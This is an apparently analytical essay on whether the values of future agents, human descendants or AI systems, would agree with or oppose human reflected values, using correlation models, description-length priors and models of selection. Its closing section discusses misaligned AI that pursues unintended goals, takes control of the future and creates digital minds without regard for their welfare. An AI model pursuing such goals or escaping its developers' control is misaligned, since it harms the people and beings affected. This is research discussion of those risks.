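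*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many. If so, we can't give them all the same probability, because the total must be 1. If each mind's probability were the same positive number, however small, the total would exceed 1, and if each were zero, the total would be zero. (This inference is not Yampolskiy's.) Anyone who assigns probabilities to individual minds therefore has to favour some over others, and the size of the space doesn't determine which.

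### When only a few things matter

Even if agents could care about thousands of things, they may care much more about a few of them. Consider the coin-toss model again, this time with 1,000 issues, where we and the agents care thirty times as much about three of them as about each of the others. If $a_i$ is how strongly both parties care about issue $i$, the correlation has the same standard deviation as it would with

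$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^4}$$

equally important issues. Here this effective dimension is about 5.6. The agents are strongly opposed to us whenever the three big issues all go the wrong way, which happens one time in eight. If all 1,000 issues mattered equally, it would practically never happen.

Some evidence suggests that human values have few dimensions. Danaher cites moral foundations theory, which proposes that five or perhaps six basic dimensions of value underlie human moral psychology. He also cites Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues, who think that moral systems combine solutions to seven basic problems of cooperation. In the random-direction model, the chance of strong opposition is 16% with five dimensions, 13% with six and 10% with seven. Because these theories are about humans, they suggest few dimensions for the values of our descendants,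 and perhaps of AI systems that learn their values from us, but not of minds in general.

Having few dimensions also makes strong agreement more likely, but it makes opposition a serious possibility only if agents could give each dimension either positive or negative weight. Danaher proposes a simple triangular map of the values that societies may adopt in the coming decades. Its corners are societies that prioritise individual intelligence, collective intelligence and artificial intelligence, each with the values that support it. Actual societies lie inside the triangle and mix the three. A society on the map can give a set of values little or no weight, but not negative weight. So if the three sets of values vary independently, the values of any two societies on the map can't be negatively correlated, even though the map has very few dimensions.

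Whether agents could have opposite preferences about an experience may depend on whose experience it is. Almost all animals that feel pain try to avoid it, so we can be fairly confident that they prefer not to feel pain themselves. But someone who avoids pain may still want an enemy to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that some people today clearly have sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences, although they believe that most human preferences about others are positive.

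This limits what someone whose reflected preferences concern only pleasure and pain can infer from the size of the preference space. Future agents could care about many things besides other beings' experiences, so a vast space makes it less likely that they will care about those experiences at all. If they do care, the two main possibilities are that they want the experiences to be better or that they want them to be worse, and the size of the space is not evidence about which is more likely.

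### The opposite of a goal is easy to describe

One common way to assign probabilities to infinitely many possibilities is to favour those with short descriptions. If $L(U)$ is the number of bits in the shortest description of a utility function $U$, we give $U$ a probability proportional to $2^{-L(U)}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. This formalises the idea that, other things being equal, we should expect simple things more often than complicated ones.

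If $V$ is the utility function that captures our reflected preferences, we can describe its opposite, $-V$, by describing $V$ and adding an instruction to reverse the sign. If that instruction takes 5 bits, $-V$ is at least $2^{-5} = 1/32$ times as probable as $V$. Reversing $-V$ gives $V$, so the same bound holds in the other direction. The two probabilities are therefore within a factor of 32 of each other, however complicated human values are.

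If $V$ takes a million bits to describe, an agent whose goal comes from this distribution has practically no chance of having either $V$ or $-V$. This is similar to the result for random directions in many dimensions. But suppose the agent already contains a description of $V$, perhaps because it has learned to predict what people want. Then we count only the bits in the instruction for what to do with $V$. If "pursue this" takes 10 bits and "pursue the reverse of this" takes 15, an agent that does one or the other has about a 3% chance of being opposed to us.

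The 3% figure comes from invented numbers and leaves out agents that use what they know about $V$ to pursue some unrelated goal, which may be far more numerous. It also doesn't estimate how often developers will make a particular mistake. But the chance of opposition is no longer astronomically small, because the complexity of human values is no longer an obstacle to it.

By the correlation-based distance from the previous section, $V$ and $-V$ are as far apart as any two utility functions can be, but by length of description they are close together. The correlation-based distance shows how different the resulting worlds would be, while description length may be more relevant to how easily an error could turn one function into the other.

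In *hyperexistential separation*, an entry last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky argues that AI designs should be far in the design space from any design that would create a hyperexistential risk, meaning a risk of an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A system that contains an exact description of our values and maximises $V$ would be close to one that maximises $-V$. He therefore recommends that the first generation of very capable systems should not contain a complete description of human values, and especially not of the things we consider worse than death. A system without this information could still kill everyone, but reversing its goal would not direct it towards the outcomes we would hate most.

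Yudkowsky also accepts a version of the argument from size. *Hyperexistential separation* says that most simple utility functions lead to a universe that merely kills us, and that far fewer lead to something worse. This is consistent with his warning, since a design close to one of those few can easily turn into it. The entry also compares the problem to a calculator that adds 17 and 17. Its design is very close to that of a calculator that gives -34, but this doesn't worry us much because engineers can prevent the error. So closeness alone doesn't tell us how likely a reversal is. That also depends on how people build such systems and what can go wrong.

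### Possible values and realistic values

Philosophers who study how values may change have had a similar debate about the space of possible values. Danaher calls it "axiological possibility space", after axiology, the study of what is good and bad. Each point in it combines a list of goods and bads, a view about who counts morally, a ranking of these goods and beings, and an attitude towards them, such as maximising or protecting. He thinks the space is too large for anyone to imagine. It includes, for example, a world where people recognise no good except the pleasure of scratching their knees. He considers this possible only in a thin sense and suggests narrowing the space with what we already know from moral philosophy, history and psychology.

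In *Future value change*, a reply to Danaher, Hopster agrees that we should leave out far-fetched possibilities and proposes a test for them. A realistic possibility must be compatible with what we know, and we must have some positive reason to take it seriously, such as a plausible mechanism that would bring it about or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching world fails this test because we have no positive reason to expect it, even though our knowledge doesn't strictly exclude it.

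Hopster also thinks that Danaher's lists of possible goods are too static. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and privacy changed from a physical idea into one about information. People in England condemned birth outside marriage until the early twentieth century, but hardly anyone there now regards it as a moral matter. Hopster's space therefore leaves out unsupported possibilities that Danaher's includes, but it also has room for values that Danaher's lacks because no current theory includes them.

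If we accept Hopster's test, the argument from size becomes weaker. Most of the preference space probably consists of possibilities like the knee-scratching world, which no mechanism or precedent supports. Opposition looked so improbable because there are so many of these possibilities and nearly all are orthogonal to our values. When we remove them, opposed values may make up a much larger share of the rest. Values parallel to ours may too, since people already hold something like them. Neither Danaher nor Hopster discusses this consequence.

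Some reversals do pass the test. Danaher describes a theory by the historian Ian Morris that links a society's values to how it obtains energy. On this theory, foragers valued relative equality because they had to share food when they had it. Farming societies came to see social ranks and unequal wealth as justified. Societies that run on fossil fuels are again more egalitarian, at least about politics and gender. If Morris is right, attitudes to equality have reversed at least once, and partly reversed again. This is a precedent for opposition about a single value, but not for a civilisation that wants the reverse of everything another civilisation wants.

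Hopster recommends that people who study value change to guide decisions look for realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful, because trying to estimate how likely each one is may be futile. He compares this to climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it highly unlikely that the Atlantic gulf stream would be overturned this century. Hopster believes we should probably still count an overturning as a realistic possibility, and it would do great harm. His advice seems sensible for planning, but it is less useful for deciding whether a future with humanity in it is good in expectation, because that also depends on how probable the harmful possibilities are.

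If we want a starting probability, we also have to allow for doubt about the model. Suppose we are 80% confident that preferences behave like random directions in 100 dimensions, and 20% confident that they do so in five. The overall chance of strong opposition is then about 3%, nearly all of it from the five-dimensional model. If we lower our confidence in that model to 1%, the chance is about 0.16%, which is still some 30,000 times higher than in 100 dimensions alone. We can reasonably put the chance of strong opposition at 5 in 100 million only if we are almost certain that the preference space has many dimensions. Strong agreement is exactly as likely as strong opposition in this mixture, so any reason to expect one more than the other has to come from what we know about the agents.

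## Human descendants: reflection, drift and selection

If future agents descend from us, their values will have started out as human values, so they are more likely to agree with us than agents with random preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that our reflected preferences depend partly on being human, for instance on human culture or brain structure. They infer that our descendants would share more of these preferences than extraterrestrials would, or than another species that built a civilisation on Earth after our extinction.

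How much of this advantage lasts depends on how far both sides move from the common starting point. Future agents' values change over the generations, and our reflected values differ from our current ones because reflection would change our minds. Write $F$ for the future agents' values, $R$ for our reflected values and $K$ for the values people hold now. If the changes on one side are unrelated to the changes on the other, the correlations multiply:

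$$\rho(F,R) = \rho(F,K) \times \rho(R,K)$$

For example, if $F$ and $R$ each have a correlation of 0.7 with today's values, their correlation with each other is 0.49. Even if our descendants preserved today's values perfectly, the correlation between $F$ and $R$ would be only 0.7, because reflection would have changed our values.

By the same rule, if values drift randomly and each generation's values have a correlation of $r$ with the previous generation's, the expected correlation with the original values after $k$ generations is $r^k$.

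| Correlation between successive generations | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |

In this model, drift shrinks the correlation towards 0 but does not, on average, make it negative, so parallel values become orthogonal, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect. Individual cases vary around the average, and once the starting point no longer matters, the chance of strong opposition is the same as for a random direction, which is negligible with 100 dimensions but 16% with five. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that drift could be very fast if future agents include digital minds, because some features that all human cultures share may come from the physical brain, and digital minds could lose them.

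Reflection can keep $F$ and $R$ close only if it changes them in related ways. If good reasoning leads everyone towards the same conclusions, we can let $K$ stand for those conclusions instead of today's values. $F$ and $R$ can then be close even if both have moved far from today's values.

### What better reflection would correct

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give four reasons why future agents who care about moral reflection would be better at it than we are. They will probably be more intelligent and rational. They will know more facts, and might have machines that let them experience what other beings experience. Philosophy will have advanced, and they will have more time and resources to deliberate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that such agents' values would be parallel to our reflected preferences rather than opposed, but find it difficult to estimate how much the two would overlap.

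Some moral disagreement comes from mistakes, which better conditions for reflection would remove. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If most disagreements are like this, people who learn more should find their views moving closer together. But a conservationist and a campaigner against wild animal suffering could learn everything about ecology and still want different things.

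The history of philosophy gives little reason to expect time alone to settle such disputes. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010) develops an argument from Nietzsche that philosophers have reached no rational consensus on any foundational claim about morality in two thousand years. They disagree about whether the reasons for an action or its consequences make it right. Those who choose consequences disagree about whether to count utility or human perfection, and those who choose utility disagree about what it is. These philosophers have spent their careers on the question, so a lack of interest can't explain their disagreement.

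Philosophers may fail to agree because humans are bad at philosophy. Forethought quotes Bostrom's speculation that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. If he is right, their disagreement is weak evidence about what much more intelligent minds would conclude. That removes a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that more intelligent minds with different starting points would agree.

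Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument also applies only to agents who care about moral reflection. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject an open-ended search for what is good, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien. Politicians, for instance, usually choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. People might use superintelligent advisers in the same way. Even excellent arguments might not persuade them, just as we would struggle to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

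### Different procedures may lead to different values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on people's reflected wishes, meaning what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

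Answering most moral questions takes much more than one missing fact. Yudkowsky next imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want for a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he would have to consider moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Even one person's reflection may have no single endpoint. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred's life branched into several parallel histories, the different Freds would probably write different AIs.

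Yudkowsky names three difficulties in extrapolating what a person would want. "Spread" means that we can't predict a single result, for instance if Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self, who would find it incomprehensible if the distance were long.

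The proposal allows for disagreement, since the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. It would also leave options open where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky's proposal would also need less agreement to prevent something than to promote it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify making people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The rule is a precaution, so it isn't evidence that people would agree more about what is bad than about what is good. But if they would, our reflected preferences may settle fairly clearly which futures to avoid, but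 very little about which to create.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions idealising subjectivism, the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. The view had been something like his own best guess about ethics, but he finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity in it.

The circularity appears when we choose a procedure for reflection. We might want to use the one our idealised selves would recommend, but we need a procedure to find out who those selves are. If we rely on our present attitudes instead, they may not favour any one procedure, and then the answer is indeterminate. As for passivity, Carlsmith concludes that you can't forever try to approximate the self you would become in ideal conditions, and that you have to actively create yourself, often here and now. On this view, reflection is partly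 a series of decisions, and two careful people could decide differently without either making a mistake.

According to *On the limits of idealized values*, certain strong empirical assumptions might make idealising subjectivism more workable. One is that nearly all the procedures people would accept lead to the same values, though nobody knows whether they do.

If it is false, we need a different standard for judging future agents. Suppose there are ten procedures we would trust equally, and the values they lead to have an average correlation of 0.6 with each other. If future agents had followed one of the ten perfectly, their values would typically have a correlation of only 0.6 with the result of any other. They would agree with our possible reflected selves about as well as those selves agree with each other, so the low correlation would not show that anything had gone wrong with their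 values.

### Would powerful people converge on what is good?

In their Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this WAM-convergence, for "widespread, accurate, and motivational". The motivation has to be a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who fights racism has this motivation if she does so because she thinks it is best and would switch to something else if she learned that it was better. She lacks it if she would go on fighting racism regardless, even if fighting racism is in fact best.

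Forethought argues that WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not there is a moral truth. Moral realists believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, everyone who reflects has the same facts to discover, and Forethought accepts that this makes convergence more likely. But the correct moral view would probably seem very strange to most people, so they might not want to act on it.

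Some philosophers, known as internalists, think anyone who believes a moral claim is at least somewhat motivated to act on it. If they are right, people may avoid learning moral facts that would make them act against their own interests. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong without becoming any less willing to steal. If so, a whole society could discover the moral truth and ignore it. Forethought suggests that both may already happen with charity, since some people don't want to hear that they ought to give, and others accept that they ought to but still don't.

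Buhler (2023) is also sceptical. His series *What values will control the Future?* is about the values of powerful civilisations. In one post, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, he lists seven conditions for agents to do what is objectively best. There must be a moral truth, and it must be possible to find and recognise it. The agents must find something they recognise as the moral truth, accept it even if it is very counterintuitive, and be right about it. They must then succeed in acting on it and never drift away from it. Buhler gives no probabilities, but if each condition had a 90% chance of holding given the previous ones, the chance of all seven holding would be 48%. At 70% each, it would be 8%.

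Some people say they would not meet the condition of accepting the moral truth. Buhler quotes Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, as saying that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but wouldn't feel obliged to obey it. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* raises a similar doubt about people who say they do care about objective morality, arguing that most people who reason about moral truths are really talking about what matters to us.

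Buhler's conditions are stricter than our question requires. A commenter replied that humans fail the last four and that moral facts still occasionally influence them in ways that matter. If so, a moral truth could make future agents' values more parallel to our reflected preferences without making them perfect. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a civilisation may not be able to become truly powerful unless it can do philosophy and is generally motivated by the results, since philosophy seems to have helped the West become dominant, for example through logic and science. Buhler said that this had changed his mind somewhat, but that Dai's suggestion would require the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. A third commenter objected that the West's rise involved genocide and colonisation, so science gave it power rather than better morals.

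If moral realism is false, no moral truth exists independently of us. In that case, moral views that match what people would want after reflection are more likely to motivate them, but there is less reason to expect different people to reach the same views. Forethought imagines two people who become classical utilitarians and so want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Forethought compares such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an enormous haystack. They may also reflect differently, for instance by giving different weights to their initial intuitions and to a theory's simplicity.

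This conclusion is compatible with much of what Brauner and Grosse-Holz say. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value we could achieve, so even a small disagreement can lose most of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly claim that opposition is unlikely. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best may each think that the other wastes resources, but neither has reason to think that the other is making the world bad. Their values would be somewhere between parallel and orthogonal, and would be opposed only if one valued experiences that the other considered bad.

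### Evidence from present values

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought considers this weak evidence that humans are close to sharing the same values. Health, wealth and autonomy help people achieve nearly any goal, so even people with very different goals can agree that they are good.

Some of the agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy in the 19th century, and the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890, the Church's president announced a divine revelation that plural marriage should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it began with federal pressure rather than a better argument.

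People also have not done much moral reflection yet. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whatever directions they take. If they each walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction will put them far apart. Present values may agree well because nobody has moved far from $K$ in the formula above. Future technology could let people go much further, for example by copying their minds into computers and then modifying themselves in ways they choose.

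Moral progress may be weaker evidence than it looks. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and become democracies. We learned our values from these societies, so we would be expected to see the changes as improvements. Forethought also offers explanations for the changes that give no reason to expect more progress. Liberal values may have spread because of historical accidents, such as who won the Second World War and the Cold War. Those values may suit industrial economies, which advanced AI could replace with something very different. Or countries may have adopted similar values because this made trade easier and war less likely.

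Some moral views also imply that things have got worse. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing, might regret that families have become smaller. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and farmers now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. Factory farming is particularly relevant to sentient tools. Groups that suffered discrimination helped to end it by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds if engineers designed them never to complain.

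The World Values Survey provides more systematic evidence by asking people in many countries about their beliefs and values. Local organisations interview at least 1,000 people per country about every five years, mostly face to face, according to *Work Motivation*, a study that uses the survey's data. *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level* defines two scales that researchers often use to summarise the answers. One measures how far people put individual choice ahead of survival needs, and the other measures how far they put modern values ahead of traditional ones such as religion and conventional family values. According to Forethought, societies tend to move towards individual choice and away from tradition as they industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge.

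Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed survey answers that 406,185 people in 76 national cultures gave between 1981 and 2022, and found that values had diverged. Values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between high-income Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout the period, and the values of neighbouring countries within the same region grew more similar over time.

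These results are compatible with a general trend towards liberal values. Suppose one country's score for tolerance rises from 40 to 80 and another's from 35 to 45. Both become more tolerant, but the gap between them grows from 5 points to 35. The slower country might catch up later, and 40 years is a short time in the history of human values. But anyone who believes that modernisation and contact between cultures are already making the world's values more alike has to explain why the gaps have widened.

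The survey records what people think now, so it can't directly show whether they would agree after reflection. The importance of income and geography suggests that values depend heavily on people's circumstances and neighbours. Drift and social pressure could explain this at least as well as reasoning could, although richer countries also have more schooling, which may help people reflect.

### Does selection favour patience?

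Values can also change without anyone changing their mind, if people with certain values have more children or gain more wealth or influence than others. Some people fear this process will eventually eliminate kindness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered this worry and still expect a considerable fraction of future agents' preferences to be other-regarding.

In the 2013 post "Why might the future be good?", the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued, more optimistically, that evolution does not favour selfishness as such. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a person who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need to survive, acquire resources and defend them. If both understand this, neither gains an advantage from their ultimate goal. Crawford (2024) later criticised this argument in *Should we expect the future to be good?*.

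Christiano offers two explanations for why this doesn't resemble the history of life so far. Animals rarely choose actions by working backwards from a distant goal, so those that spread most are usually those whose immediate drives make them spread. Humans also can't reliably pass on their values, since each child grows up with its own. Both limits could disappear if people learned to create successors, such as machine minds, and to choose their values. Natural selection would then favor what Christiano calls "patience", because the people who cared most about the future would have the most influence on the next generation.

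For example, suppose all wealth earns the same return, but impatient people spend more, so their wealth grows by 1% a year while patient people's grows by 4%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they will have about 16% after 100 years, 78% after 200 and over 98% after 300. Influence will shift from preferences about one's own near future to preferences about the distant future. Christiano expects that, on reflection, people's long-term preferences would mostly be fairly well aligned with each other. He guesses that a future based on a mixture of them might be about ten times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

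The essay *the future of values* adds that selection would continue even if parents could give their children exactly their own values. Some parents would still have more children than others, so the population's values would change without anyone choosing this. If parents also gave their children traits they lacked themselves, such as a stronger work ethic, values could change very fast.

However, as Forethought points out, people can be selfish without caring when they get what they want. They may want to own galaxies as collector's items, or want ever more shrines to their own image. If half of the patient wealth in the investment example belongs to people who want shrines, half of it still will after 300 years. Selection for patience has removed short-term preferences, but it hasn't changed the balance between kind and selfish preferences among patient people. There may also be too little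 time for this selection to take effect if someone makes the major decisions soon and those decisions last.

Altruism might also grow because future people will be much richer, and people may tire of spending on themselves before they run out of good causes. Forethought checks this idea against today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, this would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly 6% of that income. So great wealth has not yet led to mostly altruistic spending. But this figure understates billionaires' altruism if many of them plan to give little now in order to give more later.

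In a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Crawford divides Christiano's argument into three premises. The first is that people who care strongly about the future will have more influence over it than people who don't. The second is that their values are, by Christiano's standards, only modestly worse than his own. The third is that the future will be good if people with such values shape it. Crawford calls people who care strongly about the future "longtermists" and those who don't "shorttermists". He calls longtermists who roughly share Christiano's values "aligned".

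To test the argument, he uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to model how the shares of different groups in a population change:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $x_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is the rate at which it spreads its values, and $\bar f$ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when its rate is above the average. If there are only two groups and one always has the higher rate, its share approaches 100%.

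The speed of selection depends on the difference between the groups' growth rates. Suppose aligned longtermists start at 1% and shorttermists have a growth rate of 1 per year. If the longtermists' rate is 1.5, they reach about 11% after 5 years and 60% after 10. If it is 1.1, they need about 17 years to reach 5%. Crawford gives 7 years for this case, which does not fit his equation.

Crawford then adds a third group, fanatics who care strongly about the future but want something very different from what Christiano wants. They start at 0.2% and have a rate of 1.8. The aligned longtermists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls below 1% again after 21 years. By then nearly everyone is a fanatic, so selection has favoured concern for the future, as Christiano predicted, but not the values he wants.

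Crawford finds it implausible that either group would always spread faster. In another version of the model, ten rival groups take turns growing quickly. Each rival has a growth rate of 2 for one step in ten and 0.8 for the other nine, while the aligned longtermists' rate is always 1.5. At every step, some rival is spreading faster than the aligned longtermists, but each rival's average rate is only 0.92, so the longtermists still come to outnumber them. The outcome depends on average growth over a long period, which nobody knows how to predict, and on how much influence each member has. Aligned longtermists may gain influence by reasoning well and cooperating, while others may gain it by seizing power.

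Crawford also questions whether longtermists will have more influence than shorttermists. Longtermists have reasons to be cautious about radical or irreversible actions. They take the size of the stakes seriously, and they know they can't predict the consequences well and their values might change on reflection. Shorttermists may act more boldly. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whom he considers a shorttermist. Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris Climate Agreement could have had large long-term effects.

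This objection seems weaker than the one about fanatics. A shorttermist president's decision can affect the climate for centuries without making later generations share the president's preferences, so the example doesn't show that shorttermists' values will last. The objection would be stronger if a shorttermist could take some bold action that permanently fixed everyone's values, because selection for patience would then stop.

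Crawford thinks that even complete control by aligned longtermists would not guarantee a good future. They might fail to build AI systems that share their values, or succeed and later reject those values on reflection. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain, meaning that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. He doesn't claim that the future will probably be bad. Given these criticisms, Christiano still has a reason to expect future agents to care about the long term, but much less reason to expect their values to be parallel to ours.

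### Does selection favour expansion?

Buhler argues in *Predicting what future people value*, the opening post of his series, that our descendants' values could differ from ours in predictable ways, partly because selection might favour particular values. He is responding to the view that their values will either be similar to ours or be impossible to predict. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, he argues that some values lead agents to colonise space faster than others do. If so, other things being equal, we should expect the agents who control the most territory to have those values.

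He illustrates this with two countries. The Danes follow the moral truth, which in this example tells them to promote one thing and avoid another. The French just want as much territory as possible. The Danes have to spend some resources making sure their colonies don't create what they want to avoid, while the French can spend everything on expansion. The French will therefore tend to expand faster, whatever the moral truth is.

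This kind of selection could happen between civilisations or within one. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation would matter much more, unless somebody fixes its values early on. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that if nobody owns territory before colonists reach it, those at the leading edge of an expanding civilisation will come to value mainly whatever keeps them there.

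A common objection is that nearly everyone has a reason to expand first and pursue their real goals later. Buhler cites Carl Shulman, who argued that agents who wanted to create as many rich, happy lives as possible would expand nearly as readily as agents who wanted only to expand. The argument works for goods that agents can create after securing territory, but less well for agents who want to avoid causing harm while they expand, because they can't postpone that. Buhler therefore expects our most expansionist successors not to care much about suffering.

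The strength of this effect also depends on physics. If every civilisation can travel at close to the speed of light, enthusiasm for expansion will make little difference. A civilisation that expands in all directions at 99% of the speed of light fills only about 3% more space than one that expands at 98% for the same time, but nearly eight times as much as one that expands at 50%.

The effect may also be confined to the frontier. A commenter on Buhler's series noted that most people in a mature civilisation would live in its interior, where surviving for a long time on limited resources might matter more than speed. The commenter added that a civilisation can't spend the same resources on both expansion and internal competition. Buhler himself considers his thesis trivially true but is quite uncertain how much it matters. When another commenter asked what progress this kind of research had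 made, he mentioned work by Hanson and Bostrom and said it had raised important considerations, but he didn't claim it had made successful predictions.

If selection for expansion is strong, future agents' values will probably be orthogonal to ours. Agents that want only territory would have no desire to cause suffering, but they would do nothing to prevent it as a side effect. Their descent from humans would also matter less, because any civilisation that expanded for long enough would come to have similar values, whether or not its founders were human.

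### How to tell drift from reflection

Future agents will probably think that their values are better than ours whether those values come from reflection, drift or selection, so their opinion is not much evidence of which process produced them. Comparing groups that started with different values and had little contact would be more informative. Such groups should become more alike as they reflect if reasoning leads to the same conclusions from different starting points, and should usually become less alike if they are drifting. Present countries are a poor test because they trade with, imitate and threaten each other, which can make their values similar without any reasoning.

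We could also ask whether individuals have changed their minds. If younger people hold different values from their parents but few people change their views during their lifetimes, the change probably doesn't come from weighing reasons. If many people do change their minds, this looks like reflection when it follows new evidence or a new argument and happens even when people lose money or status by it. It looks like drift when it follows a new law or source of income and disappears when the legal pressure or the income does.

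People who change their minds for good reasons should usually be able to explain those reasons to someone who still holds the old view. Yudkowsky's notion of distance is useful because we should be more confident about changes that the earlier person would accept after a short explanation. But a failed explanation doesn't prove that the change was drift. A Sumerian priest would not have understood online privacy, and we may be just as unable to understand our descendants' values.

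The treatment of powerless beings may be the best single test of what shaped a society's values. Chickens and digital minds that never complain can't reward people who care about them or punish people who don't, and caring about them may slow a civilisation's expansion. One society might come to care about them by chance, but if many separate societies did so despite the disadvantage, reflection would be a more likely explanation than drift or selection.

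## AI systems as the future agents

If an AI system came to control the long-term future, its values would come from its training, whether or not its developers intended them. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz used misaligned AI as their main example of future agents with values orthogonal to ours. They wrote in 2018, before large language models became common. These models learn by predicting text that people have written, and experiments on them now give some evidence about how AI values form. Part of that evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI's values are drawn at random from a vast space of possible preferences.

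### Why the 2018 article expected indifference

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that cooks without supervision. It correctly works out that the family's pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner, because nobody has told it that the family loves the pet. The harm comes from an omission in the goal its designers gave it, not from a wish to hurt anyone. In films about machines that set out to enslave humanity, by contrast, the machine's goal is directly opposed to human values. Sarma and Hay conclude that an arbitrary AI system with human-level abilities may have goals that are neither compatible with ours nor opposed to them.

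Sarma and Hay call the habit of expecting AI systems to resemble humans "anthropomorphic bias", and observe that it almost always comes with an expectation of malice. The two expectations belong together because hatred and revenge are human motives that a paperclip maximiser lacks. The argument against expecting malicious AI is therefore only as strong as the argument that AI systems will be unlike us. Yet Sarma and Hay suggest that developers may need to build in some human features, such as the basic emotions that humans share with other mammals, so that a system can learn our values more safely.

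In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's scenario, humanity loses control to a system that is nothing like humans, perhaps because controllable AI is very hard to build. Even a system that starts out under control might lose its original goals, since keeping them fixed while it learns and improves itself could take a lot of resources. They think such a system would probably colonise space, and that it might create many digital minds as tools without caring about their welfare. They didn't entirely rule out malice, and elsewhere in the article they give misaligned AI as an example of "indifferent or malicious agents", without saying how likely each kind is.

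### Two views of what training produces

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, every human will die. One premise is that nobody designs an AI system's goals the way engineers design a bridge. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight. Biologists can link some genes to particular traits, but AI engineers know less about how a model's billions of internal numbers relate to its behaviour.

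The online *Resources for Chapter 4* accompany the book's chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" and ask why a system trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things. Soares answered with an analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Humans evolved to enjoy sweet and fatty foods, which led them to eat healthily in the ancestral environment. Then they invented fast food and Oreos. Their desires had always differed slightly from what was good for them, and new technology made the difference large.

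The correlation measure shows how this can happen. Suppose that leaves, roots and ripe fruit score 1, 2 and 3 for taste and the same for health, so the correlation between taste and health is 1. Then someone invents biscuits, which score 10 for taste and 0 for health. The correlation over the four foods is about -0.63, and a person who always eats the tastiest food will eat only biscuits, even though their tastes have not changed and they do not dislike health.

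Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a small mismatch between an AI system's goals and what its developers rewarded, and a large increase in what the system can do. The goals need not be random. They might be closely related to what the developers rewarded, as a taste for sugar is closely related to nutrition. They could still be effectively alien, in that we would get almost nothing we value from a world that satisfied them.

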